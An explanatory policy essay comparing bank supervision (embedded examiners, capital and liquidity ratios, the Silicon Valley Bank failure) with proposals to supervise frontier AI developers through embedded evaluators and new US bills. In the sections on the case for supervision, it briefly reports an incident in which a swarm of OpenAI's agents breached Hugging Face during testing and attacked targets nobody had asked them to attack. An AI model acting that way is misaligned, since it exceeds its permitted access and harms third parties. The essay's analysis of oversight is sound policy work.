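# Where the bank supervision analogy breaks down for frontier AI developers

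## What bank examiners do, and why some want the same for AI developers

Bank supervision is the continuous oversight of banks by public officials who can demand a bank's private information and use their own judgement about what the bank must change. Bank regulation, in the narrower sense, means writing fixed rules and penalising firms that break them. Three federal bodies do most of the supervision in the United States. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation supervises many of the rest. The largest banks have embedded examiners, who are assigned to one bank for years and often work in its offices.

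Since 2025, researchers, executives and legislators have proposed a similar arrangement for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave six outside evaluators desks and laptops and cited resident bank examiners as the precedent.

### How supervision differs from enforcing rules

Most regulators check firms against rules. An agency writes the rule, an inspector visits the factory or restaurant, and the owner pays a penalty for any violation. In *Clinical supervision*, a lecture he gave as head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's bank supervisor, Woods (2026) contrasted this with what his own staff do. They watch each large bank continuously. They read its business plans, risk frameworks and financial results, decide what could threaten its soundness, and tell it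 what to do about the threat, whether or not it has broken any rule. To support this work, legislatures have let supervisors demand information, fine firms, approve or remove senior managers and directors, and revoke a bank's licence.

Woods compared bank supervisors to several occupations. Inspectors and prosecutors deal with breaches that have already happened. A fire warden comes closer, because firms can break rules between visits and the rules go out of date. He settled on a doctor, who forms a hypothesis about what is wrong with the patient, runs tests, talks to the patient and changes the diagnosis when new information arrives. He added the public health official, since one bank's failure can spread to others. Doctors don't tell patients which car to buy, and he thinks supervisors should likewise leave a bank's daily commercial decisions to its managers.

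Governments supervise banks this closely partly because bank failures cost so much. Woods cites research that puts the average cost of a financial crisis, even a well-managed one, at around 43% of GDP in present value, and most of it falls on people other than the bank's executives and shareholders. But governments handle many other expensive dangers with ordinary rules, so cost alone doesn't explain the method. Woods's explanation is that a bank and its product are the same thing. A deposit is a debt the bank owes its customer, so the customer's money is only as safe as the bank. The public therefore has an interest in the health of the bank itself, and officials need to know its private business to protect that interest.

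Until 1979 the Bank of England had no formal role in supervising banks and relied on persuasion. In the 1920s its governor, Montagu Norman, thought Barclays and Lloyds had put themselves at risk by acquiring overseas businesses, but he could not make them sell. He denied those subsidiaries access to the Bank's facilities, with little immediate effect. Parliament gave the Bank formal authority only after a string of bank failures in the 1970s, when by some accounts as few as six people worked directly on supervision.

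Supervisors need rules as well as powers. Woods rejects the extreme case, in which supervisors have so much authority that a country needs no rulebook. Banks could not know what supervisors expected of them, two supervisors might treat the same conduct differently, and legislatures would struggle to hold either of them to account. Bank examiners therefore exercise their discretion on top of many binding requirements. Frontier AI has far fewer of these, so an AI supervisor would initially have to decide more for itself and would have fewer rules to cite when a company objected.

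### A year inside a large bank

At the start of each year, the Federal Reserve draws up a plan for the team embedded at each large firm, and it evaluates its own work when the cycle ends. In 2014 it assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest and most important US bank holding companies, and other agencies had their own staff on the banks inside those groups. Embedded examiners don't have to work on the premises. The OCC tends to station them permanently in bank offices, while the UK authorities tend not to, because examiners can get nearly everything that matters in a bank electronically. A long assignment matters more than being on site, because it teaches the team how the firm makes decisions and whom to ask.

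The team spends most of its time reading. Large banks send daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on their business lines, risk management and internal controls. Bank employees compile this material, often for their own managers first, so examiners rely largely on information the bank has selected. As a safeguard, examiners have the right to ask for anything else, and the bank knows that an evasive answer will bring a longer and more expensive inquiry.

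Examiners learn things in meetings that the reports leave out. They regularly meet with directors, senior executives and specialists in the business lines, and do so more often when they have concerns. They might ask about things no standard form would capture, such as how a lending chief became comfortable with a particular loan.

Besides this steady monitoring, the team examines particular subjects in depth, such as how the bank approves commercial property loans. Examiners look first at the process: who signs off, what evidence they rely on, and whose job it is to disagree with them. The bank remains responsible for managing the risk. Examiners check the raw data when a question is important enough, or when they suspect that the bank's summaries are misleading. In a horizontal examination, supervisors ask several banks the same question at once, so a weak answer stands out.

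When examiners find a weakness, they write a supervisory finding, a notice that the bank must correct it. The Federal Reserve calls this a "matter requiring attention" and has a separate version for urgent problems. The bank replies with a plan and a timetable, and examiners later check whether the fix worked. Examiners also rate banks. The Federal Reserve rates the largest holding companies it supervises on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls, using both examiners' judgement and figures such as the capital ratio (loss-absorbing funds divided by assets). Ratings and findings are confidential, so depositors and investors normally don't see them.

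A bank that does not fix its problems faces formal orders. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk management. The Fed lifted the limit in 2025. It had based the order on a judgement about how people ran the company, and did not allege that the bank had too little capital. Someone who only enforces rules does not have to make that kind of judgement.

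### The reasons for copying it

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a legal analysis by Wills for the research organisation GovAI, makes the fullest argument for supervising AI developers as banks are supervised. Wills defines supervision as the combination of powers to gather information outside the normal investigatory process and discretion about how to act on that information. He would have legislatures prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Officials would begin with regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and test results, and could then request more information, read internal documents and observe meetings. At first they might do little more than pass good safety practices from one company to another. If they found a serious risk, they could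 delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

Wills favors supervision mainly because of uncertainty. Rules for a fast-moving technology soon become outdated, and when he wrote, he regarded many of the gravest AI risks as still speculative. A supervisor can watch, learn and hold off on strict rules until there is evidence to justify them. Supervision also covers internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Outsiders have no other dependable way to learn about such use.

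A fixed rule can fail to cover the incidents it is meant to catch, as a bill now before Congress shows. Two members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would require developers to report certain incidents and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it counts only incidents outside structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so on that reading the bill would not have covered it. A supervisor with a general right to information could still have asked for the logs, but only after learning of a reason to ask.

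In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind the essay, Wills accepts supervision only where no other approach can achieve the goal, where the goal matters more than the dangers of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could succeed. The AI case is strong on the first two tests if one accepts his view of the risks. The third is harder to meet because it depends on whether an AI supervisor would have tools and staff comparable to a bank supervisor's. He also concedes that officials may defer to companies that pay far higher salaries (a mild form of regulatory capture), that companies may be unsure how to comply, that the supervisor's remit may gradually expand, and that an agency holding developers' secrets becomes a target for hackers.

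Others argue for regulating the company instead of the model by asking whom a law should cover. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) start from SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1 and o1-mini, models trained to reason at length before answering. The smaller model almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that a law should apply to large developers, identified by their annual spending on AI research, for example. They think it should address everything risky those developers do, including how they guard technical secrets and whether insiders could sabotage critical systems.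 They cite finance and insurance as industries where American law already regulates the firm because its products change quickly. They take no position on what the law should require of developers, so their argument supports regulating AI developers as companies, as banks are regulated, but doesn't necessarily support using examiners.

Bank executives and bank supervisors both want the bank to survive. Woods describes this as a partly shared interest in the firm's health and sees it as one reason supervisors need independence of mind. The comparison with AI developers is weaker here than it looks, because the public interest lies mainly in what a developer builds and how carefully it works, and only indirectly in whether the company thrives. A developer can be in excellent financial health while one of its models helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, and the dangerous model may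 be the one that sells. The argument for watching the whole company therefore needs a different basis from the one Woods gives for banks. A better basis is that some dangers arise during training, internal use and day-to-day security, and a test of the finished product would come too late for those.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, moved towards that argument during 2026. In June he took the Federal Aviation Administration as his model and argued that AI systems, like aircraft, should pass technical inspection before release, as The Decoder reported in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. By September he was worried about events inside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing AI development because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors and because, in the Hugging Face breach, a swarm of OpenAI's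 agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could verify its safety commitments, report incidents and assess its training processes as well as its finished models.

Amodei's essay mentions banks only briefly, remarking that embedding evaluators "has precedent in the banking industry", where supervisors sometimes work among a bank's employees. He puts more weight on checking promises. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says embedded evaluators can verify "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. If rival developers agreed to slow down, each would want that assurance about the others. Bank examiners do nothing quite like this, since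 banks have not promised one another to grow more slowly. Anthropic has since drawn the comparison more fully. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company reasons that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators put examiners inside to catch dangerous risk-taking in time. Anthropic admitted that the parallel is imperfect.

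Dedicated oversight teams are expensive, which limits how widely they can be used. In the United States, finance and nuclear power are the main industries that have them, because accidents there can be ruinous and there are few large firms or plants. Frontier AI also has few companies; Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American ones.

### Where things stood in December 2026

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered Amodei's September essay by promising that his company would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic acted first, on 15 October, by giving six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants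 outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture stay off limits. Clubic explained that Anthropic particularly fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies.

METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's consent. Anthropic can insist on redactions in narrow categories, but METR can tell the public if it thinks a redaction is unjustified. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval.

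METR has access close to that of an embedded examiner, but its authority is closer to Montagu Norman's in the 1920s, since it cannot order Anthropic to change anything and no law obliges Anthropic to keep it on. Unlike American bank examiners, METR can publish its findings, but this puts pressure on Anthropic only if customers, investors or politicians react. Publication also depends on the terms developers agree to. Reuters reported, in a story carried by CNA, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had later become more open in negotiations. Unlike banks, which do not pick their examiners, the developers choose their own reviewers, a practice that worried experts Reuters consulted.

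Six evaluators may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the bank analogy works against Anthropic, because large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. He predicted that the evaluators would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people per firm in 2014, which supports his point on the raw count. But Anthropic employs far fewer people than the largest banks, so the amount of material each evaluator has to get through would be a fairer measure.

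The federal government's efforts have so far been voluntary. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on independent evaluation in September. President Trump described it as "morally binding". MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reported that Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, told a conference in October that moral authority would not be enough, because profit and competition push every company towards speed. The White House's Super Intelligence Force later set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. Unlike bank examiners, who answer to the state, these auditors would be hired and paid by the companies they audit.

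Congress had several bills before it and had passed none. The best known, the FRONTIER Act, dates from 23 July. It would require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that grow with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The reviewers would be independent verification organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). OpenAI supports the audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The original text would have stopped states from adding new obligations in these areas. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed a revision on 19 November that would let stricter state laws stand, Broadband Breakfast reported. Both versions rely on private reviewers, which makes the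 bill closer to financial auditing than to supervision.

The SAFE AI Act, a newer proposal, comes much closer to the bank model. This discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House would embed government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and public deployment, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The Commerce Secretary could block a release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, a power similar to the Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem. Schiff's rival MONITOR Act would instead require approval before each release, again with independent organisations doing the testing.

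In November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include embedded evaluators and a separate requirement for testing and auditing, so he now wants both aviation-style and bank-style oversight. Bills that do not pass by early January lapse with the old Congress, and Democrats will then control both chambers. Although voters told pollsters that AI had weighed heavily on their choice, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found the party's plans for AI still unsettled at the start of December.

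### What the bank model takes for granted

Bank examiners rely on several conditions that legislators will need to reproduce if they copy the job. The law requires banks to open their books to examiners and act on their findings. Examiners and bankers share measures of risk, above all the capital ratio, that show whether a bank is growing safer or weaker. Banks usually change slowly enough for an annual round of plans, examinations and ratings to keep up. Supervisors can recruit and keep people who understand the business well enough to argue with those who run it. Many comparable banks operate within reach of the law, so examiners can judge one against another, and a bank cannot easily escape them by moving abroad. If a bank still fails, the authorities can put it through resolution, the legal process for closing or restructuring it while its essential services continue.

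## How capital and liquidity ratios guide bank examiners

A bank's capital is money it does not have to repay on a fixed date, mainly what its shareholders have invested and the profits it has kept. When borrowers default, the loss comes out of capital, and depositors are safe until the capital runs out. Examiners therefore check how much capital a bank has relative to the risks it takes. They also check how much cash it could raise quickly, because a bank with enough capital can still run out of cash if too many depositors withdraw their money at once.

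### Three ratios and their minimums

The common equity tier 1 ratio, or CET1 ratio, uses the strictest definition of capital:

CET1 ratio = common equity tier 1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Common equity tier 1 capital is ordinary shares plus retained profits, less items such as goodwill that would be worth little if the bank failed. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying the value of each asset by a percentage that depends on the type of asset, then adding the results. Under the standard US weights, Treasury bonds count at 0%, most ordinary home mortgages at 50% and most business loans at 100%. A bank with $10bn of Treasuries, $20bn of mortgages and $50bn of business loans has total assets of $80bn but risk-weighted assets of $60bn.

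US banks need a CET1 ratio of at least 4.5% and are expected to keep a buffer of at least 2.5 percentage points above that. A bank that dips into the buffer faces limits on dividends, so the practical minimum is 7%. Large holding companies often need a bigger buffer, and the eight most systemically important ones must also meet a capital surcharge.

The leverage ratio ignores the differences between assets:

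Leverage ratio = tier 1 capital ÷ average total assets

The leverage ratio is a bank's Tier 1 capital (common equity plus some kinds of preferred shares) divided by its total assets, and the minimum is 4%. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, points out the ratio's weakness, which is that a bank needs as much capital for a short-term Treasury bill as for an unsecured loan to two people starting a business in a garage. Most regulators treat the leverage ratio as a backup, in case an asset they thought safe turns out to be risky.

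The largest banks also calculate a supplementary leverage ratio, which counts commitments that don't appear on the balance sheet. Its minimum is 3%, with an extra requirement for the eight most important groups. Until April 2026, that extra requirement was two percentage points for the holding companies and three for their banks. It is now lower, at half of the surcharge each group would owe under the international formula, and no more than one point for the banks.

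The liquidity coverage ratio deals with cash:

Liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows in a 30-day stress

High-quality liquid assets are cash, Treasuries and other things a bank can sell quickly without much loss. The regulation specifies how much money the bank should expect to flow out. It assumes, for instance, that households withdraw 3% of their stable insured deposits, and that ordinary companies withdraw 40% of uninsured deposits they don't need for daily operations. The largest banks must keep the ratio at 100% or more. Some mid-sized banks have a lower requirement, and most smaller ones have none.

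### What follows a $3bn loss

Suppose the bank with $60bn of risk-weighted assets has $6bn of common equity. Its CET1 ratio is 6 ÷ 60, or 10%. Some of its business customers then default, and it loses $3bn after tax. That leaves $3bn of common equity and a ratio of 5%. (The example ignores the slight fall in risk-weighted assets from writing off the loans.) The bank also has $0.9bn of preferred shares and $1.5bn of subordinated debt, which is enough to meet separate minimums for broader kinds of capital.

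The bank is above the 4.5% minimum but has only half a point of its 2.5-point buffer left. At that level it cannot pay dividends, buy back shares or give executives discretionary bonuses unless its regulator makes an exception. To get back to 7%, it must add $1.2bn of common equity or cut its risk-weighted assets by about $17bn, which would mean lending much less.

Under a system called prompt corrective action, US law also sorts banks into five categories by their capital and attaches consequences to each. A bank's worst ratio determines its category. The table leaves out the thresholds for the broader kinds of capital.

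| Category | CET1 ratio | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Needs a waiver to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | Must submit a plan to restore capital; limits on growth and acquisitions; no dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Below 3% | Regulator must take further steps, such as forcing a share sale or a merger, or replacing managers |
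| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | Regulator must normally put the bank into receivership within 90 days |

The example bank has fallen from well capitalised to adequately capitalised. It now needs the FDIC's permission to take deposits through brokers, which is a quick way for a struggling bank to raise money. If it loses just over $300 million more, it will be undercapitalised and will have to send its regulator a plan to restore its capital.

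Examiners and the bank can discuss assets as different as a mortgage, a bond and a loan to a shipping company in one unit, the capital each requires. Examiners can also compare the bank with its rivals, or with itself a year earlier. The minimum is easy to interpret, because each percentage point of the CET1 ratio means shareholders can absorb a loss of 1% of risk-weighted assets before anyone else bears losses.

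The automatic steps matter because supervisors may delay acting on bad news. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, they delayed closing insolvent lenders while the losses grew. The economist Edward Kane argued that they were protecting their reputations, since a closure would look like their own failure, and hoped to leave for better-paid jobs before the closures. Congress responded with prompt corrective action, under which the steps follow once a bank's capital has fallen far enough, without an examiner having to win an argument for them. Tarullo thinks Kane's theory fits the crisis better than it fits ordinary supervision, where the bank is in no obvious danger and examiners have no closure to postpone.

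### Adding a forecast

A capital ratio describes a bank's position on the day of the report. Supervisors use stress tests to estimate how far the ratio would fall in a severe recession, so they can ask whether a bank could suffer something like that $3bn loss before it happens.

The Federal Reserve tests holding companies with at least $100bn of assets, the biggest every year. It writes a scenario, collects detailed data on each bank's loans and securities, and uses its own models to project income and losses over nine quarters. The main result is the lowest CET1 ratio each bank would reach. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10%, house prices fell by a third and commercial property prices fell by 30%. The Fed calculated that the 22 banks it tested would together lose more than $550bn and their combined CET1 ratio would drop from 13.4% to 11.6%.

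The Fed uses the projected fall to set the bank's buffer. If a bank's ratio drops from 12% to 9% in the test, and it plans to pay dividends worth 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets over the next year, its buffer is 3.5 points. It then needs a ratio of at least 8%, before any surcharge.

Officials still have to choose the scenario for a stress test. Tarullo notes that the tests have often raised the amount of capital large banks must hold, and banks have objected that the process was secret. The Fed announced in December 2024 that it would invite public comment on changes to the tests, and it has since released its scenarios and models. Banks can now plan more easily, but they can also see which assets the models treat leniently and buy more of those.

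### Where the measurements slip

Many large banks outside the United States use their own statistical models to help set risk weights. In 2013 the Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators from the main financial centres, examined how much these models disagreed by asking 32 large international banking groups to assess the same governments, banks and companies as borrowers. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. These differences could move a bank's capital ratio from 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%, although most banks were within about one percentage point of the benchmark. The committee also looked at the banks' actual accounts, and attributed up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights to real differences in what the banks owned.

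At the extremes, the example bank's legal status would depend on its models. With $6bn of capital, a ratio of 12% implies risk-weighted assets of $50bn, and 8% implies $75bn. After the same $3bn loss, the bank would be adequately capitalised at 6% under the first set of models but undercapitalised at 4% under the second. Regulators have since limited the gap. Large American banks must also calculate their ratios with the standard weights and meet the requirements on whichever result is lower, and the Basel Committee agreed in 2017 that a bank's models should not cut its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard figure.

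A different weakness of standard weights is that banks adapt to them. Tarullo's example is the credit line, a promise to lend up to a set amount on request. The original international rules required capital only for lines longer than one year, so banks soon offered many lines that lasted just under a year. Regulators have closed that gap, but Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer lines that are formally "uncommitted" while privately assuring customers that the money will be there. Banks don't report these lines to regulators, so someone has to look inside the bank to find them.

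Regulators also set risk weights on the assumption that banks lend competently. Two banks can hold the same amount of mortgages at the same risk weight even if only one checked that its borrowers could pay. Their capital ratios may not differ until house prices fall and the bank that didn't check takes larger losses.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California lender to technology start-ups, is the best-documented recent case of a bank with good ratios and serious problems. At the end of 2022 its parent company reported a CET1 ratio of about 12%, far above the minimum.

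The bank had roughly quadrupled in size in a few years, as start-ups deposited the money they raised from investors. It put much of that money into long-term Treasuries and government-backed mortgage bonds, which were almost certain to be repaid but would lose value if interest rates rose. The portfolio's average duration was 6.2 years, which means that a one-point rise in market rates would cut its value by about 6%. In 2022 the Federal Reserve raised its target rate by three quarters of a point four times.

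SVB's capital ratio reflected little of the fall in the value of its bonds. Accounting rules let a bank ignore price changes on bonds it says it will hold until they mature, and most of SVB's bonds were in that category. Regulators also let all but the largest banks leave unrealised losses on their other bonds out of their capital. SVB reported about $15bn of equity at the end of 2022, but Tarullo writes that at market prices it had about minus $3bn. In March 2026, the three federal agencies proposed changing how more banks treat unrealised losses in regulatory capital. The change would not apply to bonds a bank says it will hold until they mature, so it would have missed most of SVB's problem.

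A loss on a bond does not force a bank to close if the bank can hold the bond until it is repaid. SVB could do that only while its depositors left their money in the bank, and 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, compared with about 45% across the industry. Its customers were also in one business, so when venture capital became scarce in 2022, they started to draw down their accounts at the same time.

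Other rules also failed to expose the danger. SVB was exempt from the liquidity coverage ratio until December 2022. The Fed later estimated that, under the stricter rules in force before 2019, the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets that month. SVB's parent had not yet taken a Federal Reserve stress test, and the main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 would not have tested it for rising interest rates, because they had rates staying low or falling.

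In November 2021, examiners issued six supervisory findings about how SVB managed its cash. In August 2022 they rated its parent's governance and controls deficient, and that November they issued a finding about its interest-rate modelling. By the time it failed, SVB had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Tarullo concludes from the published documents that examiners concentrated on the bank's processes for managing liquidity and paid too little attention to how little liquidity it had. The Fed's inspector general concluded that the low default risk of SVB's bonds had apparently reassured them.

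Examiners were also slow to press the points they had raised. When the bank's models produced bad results for liquidity and interest-rate risk, managers changed the models' assumptions instead of the balance sheet. Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning. In July 2022 the bank failed to meet a new requirement for a 30-day cash buffer based on its own stress test, and examiners seem to have accepted its explanation that the shortfall was only "operational". The bank also spent most of its last year without a chief risk officer.

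On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8bn and was trying to raise capital. The next day customers withdrew more than $40bn, and that evening the bank told regulators it expected another $100bn to leave on 10 March. Together, these amounts were roughly four fifths of its deposits at the end of 2022. The liquidity coverage ratio used an outflow rate of 40% over 30 days for many uninsured business deposits. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of 10 March, although its capital ratio had never fallen far enough to trigger prompt corrective action.

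### Why supervision keeps missing problems

Tarullo starts from the fact that nobody can observe a bank's chance of failing. Environmental officials can measure a factory's emissions and compare them with a legal limit, but bank regulators could not check compliance with a rule that capped a bank's risk of failure at 1%. They instead set requirements for capital and liquidity, which they can observe. A bank can meet these requirements and still defeat their purpose, as Silicon Valley Bank did. Tarullo thinks supervisors' main job today is to find such banks. He thinks they should not use private pressure to raise the requirements, because the rules already reflect a public choice about how much lending to give up for safety.

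Tarullo doubts that supervisors can do this job reliably, mainly because of the incentives examiners face rather than laziness or hopes of a job at a bank. Agency leaders can't watch what every team does, so they issue lists of priorities. Examiners who work through the list are safe if the bank later fails for some other reason, while those who drop an item to pursue a hunch take a personal risk. When Tarullo asked supervisors over the years why the fear of a bank failure did not outweigh this, they told him that a failure is unlikely and distant, while the consequences of ignoring their bosses are immediate. A checklist can also lead to trivial findings, since examiners want to show that they covered every item. Banks may therefore have good reason to complain about fussy supervision even when examiners are missing something serious.

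Outside pressure mostly pushes examiners to be more lenient. A bank that thinks its examiners are too strict can go to their superiors or to Congress, but no one complains about a flaw in a risk model that examiners missed. When the agencies proposed guidance on commercial property lending in 2006, members of Congress from both parties objected that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many of them with heavy losses on commercial property.

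Tarullo has stronger evidence about how supervision fails than about how often it fails. The public sees examiners' work mainly after a bank collapses, when every decision looks worse, and there is no record of the failures they prevented. Studies across many banks, often by researchers inside the agencies, generally find that supervision makes banks safer. But three of the 30 largest US banks failed within two months in 2023, and the Federal Reserve's reviews of its own work before the 2008 crisis had already described many of the same faults. The evidence supports his view that supervision is useful but can't be relied on to catch every bank that games the rules.

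### The 2026 rule on findings

The current leaders of the US banking agencies agree that examiners have spent too much time on process, and they are tying findings to financial harm. Under a final rule that the OCC and FDIC published in the Federal Register (2026) on 1 September, effective 2 November, examiners may issue a "matter requiring attention" for imprudent conduct only if it has materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or could reasonably be expected to materially harm it or threaten the deposit insurance fund. They may also issue one for a violation of banking law. Formal enforcement against a bank's unsafe practices sets a higher bar for future harm, which must be "likely".

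The OCC/FDIC rule defines financial harm as damage to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* (2026) notes that these are all the components of examiners' bank ratings except management. Examiners can still mention a weak procedure that has no link to financial harm as an "observation", but the bank doesn't have to fix it. Cooley's *FDIC, OCC Redefine ‘Unsafe or Unsound Practices’ and Raise Bar for MRAs* (2026) predicts that the rule will lead to fewer findings and enforcement cases. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted similar standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

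The rule is meant to limit examiners' discretion, but it sets no numerical threshold for harm. Some commenters on the draft wanted "likely" to mean a probability of at least 51%, or "material" to mean a specific fall in the capital ratio. The agencies rejected both proposals, saying that no one can put a precise probability on such events. They left the decision to examiners, who must rely on "objective facts and sound reasoning".

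Other commenters feared that the rule would make examiners wait until it was too late. The agencies replied that, throughout 2022, SVB's examiners could reasonably have foreseen a large rise in interest rates and could have issued a finding about the bank's exposure to it. That is probably right, but the rule would have made it harder to issue some of the findings about governance and process that SVB's examiners did write, and it would not have helped them notice the risk they overlooked.

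Tarullo agrees that examiners sometimes pester banks over minor matters, but he calls the restriction to material financial risks badly misguided. He also objects to a November 2025 Federal Reserve change that lets a large holding company count as "well managed" despite a deficient rating for governance and controls, as long as its capital and liquidity are satisfactory. SVB's parent would have qualified with the ratings it held in August 2022. In April 2026 the Fed also began requiring specific approval for each horizontal examination, so its examiners may have fewer chances to compare how several banks handle the same risk.

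### How much depends on judgement

Ratios matter most once a bank is visibly weak. A CET1 ratio below 4.5% has consequences that do not depend on an examiner's choice or a banker's arguments. The prospect of those consequences gives supervisors much of their authority in earlier conversations. While a bank's ratios look healthy, as they usually do, examiners rely on judgement to decide whether its loans are as good as their risk weights imply, whether its models are reliable and whether its managers will act on a warning. Woods likewise holds that supervisors should not be tied to formulaic metrics.

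Bank supervision is also much older than its ratios. Federal examiners began work after 1863, and Tarullo dates the first binding federal capital ratio to 1985. For most of that time, examiners could tell a national bank that it was being reckless, but if the bank ignored them, their main legal power was to close it, and they could do so only if it had also broken the law. They often chose to do nothing. Congress gave them milder powers from 1966, and the ratios later set an agreed point for using some of them. An AI supervisor with legal powers but no equivalent of a capital ratio would be better placed than the examiners of the 1860s, but it would have to justify each demand without an agreed minimum.

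## What AI developers have in place of a capital ratio

Developers, researchers and legislators already use several measures to decide which AI models need watching and how closely. To serve the purpose of a capital ratio, a measure would have to meet four conditions. Its unit has to be stable, so that the same reading means the same thing next year. It has to be comparable between developers. Some level of it should correspond to harm, as zero capital means that a bank's next loss falls on its creditors. Someone outside the company has to be able to check it.

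The capital ratio is imperfect because it can depend on a bank's own models, but the measures available for AI have much larger gaps.

| Measure | Stable unit | Comparable across developers | Level tied to harm | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute and revenue | Yes | Yes | No | Possible from company records |
| Time horizon | Uneven | Roughly | No | Yes, if the developer gives access |
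| Capability thresholds | No | No | Yes, in words | Needs inside access |
| Safety cases | No | With difficulty | Yes, in words | Needs inside access |
| Probability or money | Yes | In principle | Yes | Inputs are mostly expert guesses |

### Training compute and revenue

Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOPs), that a developer uses to train a model. It suits legislators because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes safety rules that would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Those companies would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results, engage at least one independent evaluator and run a security programme.

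An outsider could check these figures against chip purchases, electricity use and company accounts, but they only determine which developers the rules cover. Similarly, the $100bn asset threshold that brings a US bank holding company into the Federal Reserve's stress test doesn't measure how well the bank will do on it.

Compute is also a poor guide to what a model can do. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed larger models, and METR has since found a similar problem at Anthropic. After studying the company's research for 11 weeks, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, so a supervisor who watched only compute would have missed it.

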